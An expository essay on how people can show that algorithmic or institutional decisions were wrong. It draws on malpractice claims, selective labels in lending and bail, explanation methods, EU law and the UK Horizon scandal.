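Malpractice claims are the closest real match to the invented bank. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) compared the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York State hospitals in 1984 with statewide data on claims. Reviewers judged that negligent care had injured 280 of these patients. Eight of them had filed a claim, or 1.53% after weighting the sample to represent the whole state. Patients in the sample had filed 51 claims in all, mostly about events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* adds that the reviewers found no evidence of medical injury in 26 of the 51. The company is a malpractice insurer, so it has an interest in stressing that figure.

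Before weighting, just under 1% of the patients had suffered a negligent injury, and they had filed about 16% of the claims. At the invented bank with a 1% error rate, 13.2% of complaints were justified. These shares are close even though hardly any patients in New York filed a claim, whether or not they had suffered a negligent injury. For a given error rate, the share of justified complaints depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to the false complaint rate, which was about 20 in New York and 15 at the bank.

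A later study of malpractice claims was much more favourable to claimants. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Among the claims that involved an injury, 63% also involved an error. Part of the difference between the studies comes from definitions, since "error" covers more than negligence. The reviewers also knew how badly the patient had fared and how the litigation had ended. They were told to ignore the litigation result, but this may not have worked, since Baron and Hershey's students would also have said that they were ignoring outcomes.

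Another likely reason is that suing is hard. Plaintiffs' lawyers typically earn a fee only if the client wins, and they argue that weak cases are unprofitable. If they turn such cases away, the false complaint rate falls and the share of justified claims rises. But the same obstacles deter people with good cases, and in New York almost nobody injured by negligence sued. An institution can always improve the positive predictive value of complaints by making them harder to make, but it will usually lose sensitivity.

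Even after this filtering, 37% of the claims about injuries did not involve an error. Earlier research had put the share of claims without merit at between 40% and 80%. Studdert and colleagues found few features that set the claims without errors apart. The patients, types of claim and severity of the injuries were similar. The researchers concluded that, before filing, patients and their lawyers may find it very difficult to discover what happened. Apparently many unfounded complaints come from people who had a terrible result, could not see the reason for it and made a reasonable guess, which counts against the idea that most come from opportunists.

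### Doctors who attract many complaints

A complaint that is weak evidence about one decision may still be evidence about the person who made the decision. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 complaints that patients made about 11,148 doctors to official health commissions across most of Australia. Just 3% of the profession accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter. Complaints would be spread more evenly if they were mainly a matter of luck.

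Past complaints also predicted future ones. A doctor who had just received a third complaint had a 38% chance of another within a year. The chance was 59% after a fifth complaint and 97% after ten or more. A doctor with five earlier complaints had about six times the risk of a further one compared with a doctor who had one. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers counted only the more serious complaints, such as those about poor clinical care or sexual contact. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners*, a review of the research, notes that hospitals in the United States already work with a programme that uses patients' complaints to find high-risk physicians.

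Suppose two doctors' patients complain at the same rates as the invented bank's loan applicants, 30% after an error and 2% otherwise. One doctor makes an error with 1% of patients and the other with 10%. After 1,000 patients each, the careful doctor will have about 23 complaints and the careless one about 48. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so a regulator could tell the doctors apart with some confidence. But about 18 of the careless doctor's 48 complaints would be unfounded, and the regulator might not know which.

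The Australian figures show only that past complaints predict future ones. The commissions try to resolve disputes and generally do not rule on who was right, so Bismark and colleagues could not say how many of the complaints had merit. They also did not adjust for how many patients each doctor treated, and a doctor who treats more patients has more chances to receive a complaint. Complaint rates also vary by type of work. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* reports 112 complaints per 1,000 years of practice for Australian surgeons and 75 for general practitioners. A long list of complaints is a good reason to inspect a doctor's work, but inspectors must then find out whether the doctor makes more errors or just has a worse manner or riskier patients.

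Regulators can do this because they have thousands of doctors to compare. A bank that runs every application through one model has fewer comparisons available. It can compare the model with its previous version or with another bank's model, or test whether some groups of applicants complain unusually often. Without any such comparison, the bank can't tell whether 2,028 complaints in 100,000 refusals is a high rate.

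### Fewer people wronged, and harder to find

A falling share of justified complaints is partly a sign of better decisions. When the bank's error rate drops from 10% to 0.1%, the number of people it wrongly refuses drops from 10,000 to 100, and the number of those who don't complain drops from 7,000 to 70. Reviewers also have fewer than half as many complaints to read. The share of justified complaints was higher before, at 62.5%, because the bank was wrongly refusing one applicant in ten. Anyone who judges a complaints channel by its positive predictive value alone will therefore rate it highest where the decisions are worst.

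This reply is correct about the total harm, but it is less help to the 100 people whom the bank still wrongly refuses. Seventy of them never complain, and the other 30 complain alongside 1,998 people who were correctly refused, so a bank that rejected every complaint unread would be right 98.5% of the time.

Reading complaints properly costs money, and the cost of finding each error rises steeply as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 10%, reviewers read 1.6 complaints for every justified one, and at 0.1% they read 68. The malpractice system gives some idea of how expensive careful sorting can become, and a bank is unlikely to spend anything like that on a refused van loan. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, a claim closed five years after the injury on average, and every dollar of compensation came with another 54 cents of spending on lawyers, experts, courts and other administration.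 About 73% of the claims ended as their merits suggested they should.

A wrongly refused applicant also needs stronger evidence when errors are rarer. Suppose the courier is one of the 30, and she encloses proof that she repaid her last loan on time. If 90% of wrongly refused complainants could send such proof, and 30% of correctly refused ones could too, the proof triples the odds that her refusal was wrong. At an error rate of 10%, it raises the probability from 62.5% to 83%. At 1%, it raises it from 13.2% to 31%, and at 0.1%, from 1.5% to 4.3%. With the same proof, she would probably win at the bank with the highest error rate and lose at the one with the lowest, even if the reviewer weighed the evidence perfectly. To reach even odds at the bank with the lowest error rate, she would need evidence about 67 times as common among wrongly refused complainants as among correctly refused ones.

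Evidence that strong does exist. If the courier finds a court judgment in her file against someone with the same name, the reviewer can confirm that it isn't hers, and the bank's excellent record with other applicants hardly matters. But she has to know the judgment is there. If she can report only the result, she can offer only her conviction that she would have repaid, and many of the 1,998 others can offer that too.

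## How can a decision be shown wrong when the alternative never happened?

The courier is convinced that she would have repaid the loan, but nobody will find out because the bank refused her. Likewise, nobody sees how well a rejected job applicant would have done the job. A complaint that a refusal was factually wrong depends on the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the bank or employer had made the other decision.

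Lenders do not know whether the many people they reject would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. They cover 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. These records alone show only that between 11% and 98% of all these applications would have led to a repaid loan. The low figure assumes that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, and the high figure assumes that every one would have repaid.

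### Selective labels

In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes cases where earlier human decisions determine which labels anyone can observe. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases him. Released defendants are not a random sample, because judges try to release the people who will come back. A model could predict the behaviour of released defendants well and still be wrong about those in jail.

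Lenders have the same problem, because they see whether an applicant defaults only if they approve the application and the applicant then accepts the terms (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022).

A lender can try to estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records, a technique known as reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested this assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. A loan officer may have refused somebody for a reason that isn't in the file. Some refused applicants also have no approved counterparts. For example, LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 in 2012, so its borrowers provide no direct evidence about applicants with lower scores.

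Better statistics can only partly solve this problem. When decision-makers know more than the records show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can narrow some answers only to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the records contain everything relevant and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

### Why one repaid loan does not refute a 70% risk

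Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of default. The bank refuses him, another lender gives him the same loan, and he repays it. The refusal now looks wrong, but the 70% estimate may still have been right. It implies that three in ten applicants like him will repay, and he could be one of them. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

His repayment alone is still weak evidence against the bank's estimate, but ten such repayments together could discredit it. Suppose a rival model had put his chance of repaying at 90%, compared with the bank's 30%. His repayment would then favour the rival's estimate by three to one. If ten unrelated applicants with the same pair of forecasts all repaid, the evidence would favour the rival by 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one.

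Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) checked forecasts this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted a failure rate of 62.6%. Judges had released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, so the forecast was somewhat too high but close. The other 43.7% appeared as required, but none of them could have used that to show that the forecast was wrong.

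A forecast can also be right for a large group and wrong for a smaller one within it. The bank's 70% might be accurate for people with a certain credit history as a group but much too high for the couriers among them.

When the bank sets a threshold, it accepts that some of the applicants it refuses would have repaid, which Freiesleben and colleagues call accepting "inductive risk". It can therefore agree that the courier might well have repaid and still deny that it made a mistake. She has a better argument if equally good models give different predictions for her, but she would need access to those models to show this.

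### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from wine, which she can judge only after drinking it. The buyer of a credence good often cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni proposed this category in 1973, and its standard examples include medical treatment and car repairs.

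Goldman's novice could see whether a patient recovered after treatment. But if a dentist fills a tooth that needed no filling, the patient leaves with a tooth that doesn't hurt, just as she would if the filling had been necessary. She never sees what would have happened without it, so she has no reason to complain.

In Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel's *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), one test patient visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He was in his twenties and had slight decay between two teeth. The decay had not gone beyond the enamel, and Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth. Four reference dentists examined him and independently agreed that he needed no treatment. He brought the same X-ray to every appointment.

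Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six each, and their estimates named 13 different teeth. The average cost was 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Dentists who had earlier appointments available were more likely to recommend fillings, which suggests that some were trying to fill their schedules. On some visits the patient mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to an online service for another opinion, but this made no significant difference.

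An X-ray after the study showed that the decay had not advanced. A real patient who accepted one of the 50 recommendations would never have learned this, because the dentist would already have drilled the tooth. Gottschalk and colleagues could count the errors only because they knew the right answer before the first appointment. They could not run the same test for undertreatment, because that would have meant leaving a patient without necessary care. The experiment used one patient with one condition, so 28% is not an estimate of how often Zurich's dentists overtreat in general.

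A regulator could send invented applicants to a bank to see whether it treats similar people differently. But these applicants have no real repayment record, so the regulator could not tell which of the bank's decisions was factually wrong.

### When a third of the refusals are due to a fault

Proving that a system has a fault may not help the people it harmed. Suppose a faulty update to the bank's model raises refusals among couriers from 10 to 15 per 1,000 applicants. The fault then accounts for five of every 15 refusals. All 15 couriers may receive the same letter, and none of them can show that the fault caused her refusal.

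A reviewer who upholds a complaint only if the fault more likely than not caused the refusal would reject all 15 complaints, although five are right. If refusals had instead risen from 10 to 25, the fault would account for 60% of them, and the reviewer would uphold all 25 complaints, including ten from people whom the bank would have refused anyway. In general, if a fault multiplies refusals by R, it causes (R − 1)/R of them, which is more than half only when R is greater than two.

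American courts have applied this reasoning to drugs and toxic chemicals. Studies of large groups can show that a substance is capable of causing a disease. Whether it caused the disease in a particular person is a separate question, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned two children with limb defects whose mothers had taken the morning sickness drug Bendectin while pregnant. The court noted that birth defects occur in 2–3% of births whether or not the mother has taken the drug. California law required the families to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the injuries. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), this meant showing that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Schachtman Law,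 a website that tracks such cases, quotes the same calculation from a handbook on scientific evidence, in which a relative risk above 2 gives a probability above 50%.

The calculation can understate a fault's effect because it counts only the net increase in refusals. Suppose the bank's update also caused it to approve three couriers whom it would otherwise have refused. Only seven of the original ten refusals remain, so the update must have caused eight of the 15, which is more than half.

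The bank can settle this much more easily than a court can. Nobody can repeat a pregnancy without the drug, but a bank that has kept the earlier version of its model can run all 15 applications through it to see which it would have approved. This is harder if a loan officer made the final decision, because the officer might have responded differently to a different score. The courier cannot run the test herself, and finding that the earlier model would have approved her would show only what the bank would have decided without the fault, not whether she would have repaid.

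### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Researchers can look for what someone would have done if they had not been refused by finding similar people who had a more lenient decision-maker. In New York, the judge who hears a bail case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Some of the defendants a strict judge jails are therefore similar to ones a lenient judge released, and the court knows whether those who were released returned to court.

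Kleinberg and colleagues start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. From this group, the algorithm hypothetically jails additional people, riskiest first, until its detention rate matches that of a stricter group of judges. Because everyone in this group was actually released, the researchers never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls its version of this method "contraction".

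The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear in court. The algorithm could have reduced failures by 20.1% by jailing the same number of additional people. It would have chosen all of them from the riskiest 12% of defendants, while the stricter judges chose only a third of theirs from that group. Those judges jailed many lower-risk people while releasing riskier ones, but a jailed defendant could not have proved that he was one of the people jailed by mistake.

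A bank could use the same idea to check its refusals. Suppose it divides 200,000 applications at random between strict and lenient loan officers.

| | Applications | Approved | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officers | 100,000 | 60,000 | 57,000 |
| Lenient officers | 100,000 | 70,000 | 66,200 |
| Difference | 0 | 10,000 | 9,200 |

If the lenient officers approve everyone the strict ones would have approved, their 10,000 additional borrowers account for the 9,200 additional repayments. That is a repayment rate of 92%, so a bank with a 90% threshold should have approved that group. The conclusion fails if the lenient officers are better at spotting reliable borrowers, because skill would then account for some of the additional repayments.

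This comparison takes little effort because it uses decisions that people have already made. But it provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that such methods rely on cases where people disagree. If one AI system makes every decision with one threshold, there may be no disagreement to use. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a single model could make its decisions more consistent and thereby lose a way to discover that they are too strict.

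### Approving some refused applicants at random

A bank can create the missing evidence by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it chooses 500 of them at random, and 460 repay. That is 92%, above its 90% threshold, so on this evidence refusing the group was a mistake. No single applicant could have proved this, because anyone refused a loan had no outcome to show, and someone who received one and repaid it might just have been lucky.

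Five hundred loans leave some doubt, because a 92% repayment rate is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 94%. If 1,840 of 2,000 applicants repaid, the range would narrow to about 91% to 93%, all of it above the threshold. Repayment may also differ between groups of applicants. If 291 of the 300 applicants in steady jobs repaid but only 169 of the other 200 did, the bank was wrong to refuse the first group but, by its own rule, right to refuse the second.

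Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran an experiment of this kind with a South African lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted the new applicants they had rejected into 787 marginal cases and 705 who were clearly not creditworthy. Software then selected 325 of the marginal applicants at random and instructed the officers to approve them.

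The officers lent to only 172 of the 325. These borrowers repaid 71.5% of the loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 loans officers had approved in the normal way. The lender made an estimated profit of $32 per additional loan, less than on an ordinary one. The managers had apparently been right, although more than a quarter of the additional loans were not fully repaid. A lender charging much lower interest might have lost money on the same borrowers.

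Refusal had also harmed the applicants in ways the lender could not see from its accounts. Six to twelve months later, those selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have work than the other marginal applicants, and their households were less likely to have gone hungry. The applicants selected for approval also reported somewhat more stress.

The experiment has two important gaps. Officers were paid partly on how well loans performed, so they probably chose the safest of the 325, and the 172 borrowers may have been better risks than the marginal group as a whole. The 705 applicants in the other category had no chance of selection, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the lender was wrong about some of them.

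Random approvals lose money when borrowers default, though a bank may be able to afford them if they are a small share of its decisions. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the system's expected score by about half a percent. The simulation did not measure the full effect on cash recovered. Random approvals can also harm borrowers. In the invented example, 40 people end up with debts they cannot pay and a default on their records. The bank could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, but it would then learn less about whether applicants could have repaid the amount they requested.

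### Following refused applicants elsewhere

Some refused applicants get what they wanted from somebody else. The courier might find another lender, buy the van and repay on time. Her success would strengthen her complaint only slightly, because one repaid loan cannot refute a 70% risk. But if the bank followed several thousand refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere and found that 95% had repaid, it would have good reason to review its threshold or its model. An employer could also look at how rejected candidates performed in comparable jobs.

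This method causes the bank no additional losses, but it does not cover a random sample of the people the bank refused. The other lender also chose its borrowers, perhaps using better information, and applicants whom every lender refused have no loan to track. The loan terms may also differ. A borrower who defaults at 30% interest might have repaid at 10%, so her default does not show that the bank was right to refuse her.

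Asking people about their loans is unreliable. When Karlan and Zinman had applicants interviewed, half of those known to have borrowed from the lender in the previous year reported no borrowing at all. Credit records are more dependable, but they omit many informal loans.

### Errors that show themselves

Some decisions are too dangerous to approve at random. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, among the riskiest 1% of New York defendants, 4.8% of those whom judges released went on to commit murder, rape or robbery. A court that released such defendants by lottery would learn more about its mistakes, but it would endanger other people.

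The problem is worse in decisions about life support. If doctors withdraw it because they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered, and no hospital could continue or withdraw treatment at random to check its forecasts. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery. It therefore treats uncertain cases separately and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened. Such estimates are probably the best evidence available, but the experts may share the assumptions that led to the original decision.

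In other fields, people can still see how the alternative would have turned out. A trading program that declines to buy a cryptocurrency token can keep following its price, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* uses this to measure how rejected trades would have performed. The drivers whose cars braked for no reason could see from the empty road that it would have been safe to keep going.

Lending falls between these extremes because only one kind of error is visible. A bad approval ends in a default, which costs the bank money and may embarrass the officer who approved the loan, but after a bad refusal the bank never sees the profit it missed. If the bank corrects only the errors it can observe, it will tend to become stricter, and its default rate will fall even as it turns away more people who would have repaid.

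## Must a complainant be able to say what went wrong?

The courier can tell the bank that it has refused a reliable borrower. She has never seen her file, so she can't tell the bank that the file contains a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. Her chances therefore depend on whether the bank's complaint procedure requires her to identify the error or only to say that the decision was wrong.

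*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the "triggering" standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the "overturn" standard if it is enough to change the decision. A symptom can sometimes meet the triggering standard. Overturning a decision usually requires identifying a cause, but someone other than the complainant can do that. The paper compares the complainant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A good physician finds out by asking questions, and the paper proposes case workers who would do the same for complainants.

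One of the paper's examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skilled service jobs. A hiring algorithm considered his poor personality test results, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm knew his diagnosis but might not have realised that it was connected to the tests.

Requiring complainants to name a specific fault helps reviewers know where to look, and it deters most people who have only a grievance. But it also deters many people with justified complaints, because the evidence of the fault is on someone else's computer.

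### What an explanation of the model can show

In a mathematical analysis, Freiesleben and colleagues found that none of three popular kinds of explanation for a model's decisions gives sufficient grounds for reversing one, even when a loan applicant's own intuitions about lending are assumed to be correct. The result counts against many researchers' hope that explaining a model's decisions will tell people what went wrong.

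A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an application that would have produced a different decision. In an example using German credit data, a model refused an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. It is odd that asking for more money would help and that such a small difference would matter. Something is wrong with the model, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

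Their proof can be illustrated with two couriers. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a better than 50% chance of repayment, and its model doubles every weak applicant's estimated chance. The first courier's information supports a 20% chance, so the model gives her 40% and the bank refuses her. The second courier is almost identical, but her information supports a 26% chance, so the model gives her 52% and she receives a loan. The first courier is right that the model is faulty and that the bank should treat them alike, but the bank should have refused them both.

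Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to an application and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Each factor's weight in the formula indicates whether that factor raises or lowers the estimate for similar applications. For the German applicant, the weight on the requested amount was positive, so asking for more seemed to help. If asking for more should never help, and the formula fits closely enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applications must be wrong. This is weaker evidence still, because a wrong estimate may not change any decision. A model that gives an applicant an 80% chance when the right figure is 60% still makes the right decision at a 50% threshold.

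The third method, Anchors, looks for a combination of facts that is almost always enough to produce the same decision. In the German data, one model refused all 83 applicants who had a certain type of current account and wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. Suppose an applicant believes that people with good savings deserve such long loans. Ten of the 83 had good savings, so if she is right, the model was wrong to refuse them. Her rule may not quite cover her own case. If it does and is correct, it would settle her case without any explanation of the model, though the bank would probably dispute the rule.

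A conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition could still justify a review, but Freiesleben and colleagues consider such a conflict a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

Counterfactuals are more useful to someone who complains of discrimination. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that a rejected applicant can have sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision if the employer's model would have given an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues might not disagree, because they set ethical objections aside and consider only whether the decision matches the evidence.

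The applicant has to get the right counterfactual, though. A model might reject a woman who isn't white but accept her if she were both white and a man. Changing only one of those characteristics at a time wouldn't reveal this. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. An employer who chooses which explanation to give can also pick a harmless one, such as the lack of a PhD.

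### Three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better grounds for reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong input data and overlooked facts.

Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 of them would approve the courier. Then 70 models are wrong about her if approval is right on the evidence, and 30 are wrong if refusal is right. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models that would approve her or the share that would refuse her, whichever is smaller.

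The result depends on her recorded information being correct and on the bank's own model being in effect a random draw from the same process, so that the bank has no good reason to prefer it to the others. The 100 models are only a sample of those the process could have produced, and a small sample tends to give too low a figure.

The theorem's 30% is the minimum risk of error before anybody knows which model the bank will use, so it does not prove that this particular refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Once the bank's model has refused the courier, the refusal is wrong only if approval was right, and counting models cannot establish how likely that is. If refusal was right, the 30 models that would have approved her were wrong, but the bank's was not among them. The lower bound can also never exceed 50%, so it cannot show on its own that a refusal was probably wrong. Still,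 a 70–30 split means that an arbitrary choice could have changed the outcome, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case.

If all 100 models refused her, that should not reassure the bank much. They all learned from the same past loans, which don't show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

Cases of wrong input data are simpler. If the courier proves that the court judgment in her file belongs to someone else, and the model approves her once the bank removes it, then the refusal was wrong on the evidence. This assumes that the model decides correctly when its information is correct, which a bank that relies on the model can hardly deny. But the courier has to see her file first, and somebody has to rerun the model with the correction.

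An explanation may not reveal this kind of mistake. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a hypothetical applicant, Aisha, is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. If the bank tells her what ratio would have qualified, she can work out that hers is already lower and that the record is wrong. If the bank instead tells her that a larger deposit would have helped, which may be equally true, she learns nothing about the mistake. The bank could avoid the problem by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

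The third ground is a fact missing from the model's input. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. The courier could send a signed contract that guarantees her two years of deliveries. The refusal may have been right given the information the model used, but wrong once the contract is included. Since the model can't process a contract, the courier has to persuade an employee that the contract raises her chance of repayment enough to reverse the refusal.

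Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that a decision-maker who uses all the available information perfectly will, on average, make no more factually wrong decisions than one who uses only part of it. This is true at a threshold of 50%, which their worked counterexamples use, but it can fail at 90%. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have a 92% chance. The bank approves them all, and eight default. If more information then divides them into 50 people with a 99% chance and 50 with an 85% chance, the bank refuses the second group, although about 42 of them would have repaid. The number of wrong decisions rises from eight to about 43. The bank is still better off by its own standard, because a 90% threshold treats one default as nine times as costly as one lost good customer.

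More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it may not reduce the number of reliable borrowers the bank turns away. Complainants also choose what to send. The courier will send her new contract but won't mention that a client is about to drop her, so the bank has to consider how many applicants who would default could have sent a similar contract.

The courier can supply overlooked facts herself, but she depends on the bank for the other two kinds of evidence, because it holds her file and would have to train the additional models.

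### Rights to an explanation and rights to evidence

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR could already entitle people to much of the evidence they need. Expressing a point of view could include submitting overlooked facts, and an explanation could include a way to try other inputs or a report on how much the results of similar models differ. They present this as an interpretation of the law and concede that it could be costly for lenders and expose company secrets.

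Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act classifies as high-risk in its Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and welfare benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give them a right to test the system, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

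An explanation alone may not help a complainant much. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know why they were refused, or they may know the reason but have no evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or the forum may have no clear standards. Finally, they may win and still not get the decision corrected. Stewart argues that researchers and regulators have concentrated on the first problem and neglected the rest.

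Stewart also analysed 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. A success could be a judgment, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among cases with evidence, the success rate was 94% both when the organisation had given a detailed explanation and when it had given none. Challengers failed in all four cases where they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

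Stewart warns against concluding from these figures that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may make a judge more willing to order disclosure. One person classified all the cases, and the number of cases that failed without evidence differs slightly between two of the paper's tables.

In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised people over 50, and no access if they could only say that it was biased. The comparison is therefore partly between people who could say what went wrong and people who couldn't.

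Complaints without evidence succeeded in only one case, through political pressure. California's employment department had locked large numbers of people out of its system, and it reversed the lockouts in 2021 after a public outcry.

Stewart proposes letting people who receive an adverse decision submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to the system. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the 0.60 she needed. She can now name a cause and ask the employer to justify it. But she had to suspect that her age mattered before she could test it, and 50 queries would cover less than 5% of the 1,023 possible combinations of changes.

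### The Post Office and the reliable computer

The Horizon scandal in the UK shows the harm that can result when people who can see only a symptom have to prove its cause. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, reported shortfalls that subpostmasters, who run local branches, could not explain. They could see that the figures did not match the cash in their branches, but they could not inspect the software to find the fault.

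The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the number at only 90 in the previous 11 years, most of them also after Horizon's introduction in 1996. The average therefore rose from about eight convictions a year to more than 50.

English law had once required the prosecution to show that a computer was working properly before its evidence could be admitted, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in an act of 1999. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the change, since prosecutions could fail merely because the evidence did not meet the technical requirements.

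Courts then presumed that a "computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A subpostmaster could challenge the presumption, but the evidence that could have rebutted it was in a system the Post Office controlled. Pointing to the shortfall did not help, because the prosecution used it as evidence of theft.

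Mayer Brown notes that this presumption belongs to criminal law and that no equivalent replaced the old rule in civil cases, so it would not formally apply to the courier's dispute with her bank. But a reviewer who trusts the bank's model could put her in much the same position by asking her to prove a fault in software she can't examine.

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but reform has been slow. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) covers an attempt in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 to abolish it. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, understood from a meeting with the minister that she preferred to change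 the Criminal Procedure Rules, but he said this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from her describing stricter rules abroad, such as France's requirement that digital evidence be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

At the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly. They approved some changes to the rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) ended with the signing of a new set of rules but had no item on computer evidence.

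The committee has a point about cost, because prosecutors constantly use phone records and card payments that few defendants dispute. Chakrabarti's amendment tried to address this by exempting unchallenged evidence, but it was less clear what a defendant would need to know to mount a reasonable challenge. In the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system".

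AI makes the presumption harder to defend. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated because the criminal justice system now uses models that produce uncertain, probabilistic results. Horizon's totals should have been right if it was working properly, but a risk model can work exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong about a defendant.

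### Can AI supply the missing words?

A complainant who cannot put the problem into words can now ask a chatbot to do it. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms, estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of people's responses to its initial assessments. AI may have made some of these responses clearer and better organised. Harris (2026) adds in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI can make a significant difference for some vulnerable people and people with neurodevelopmental conditions.

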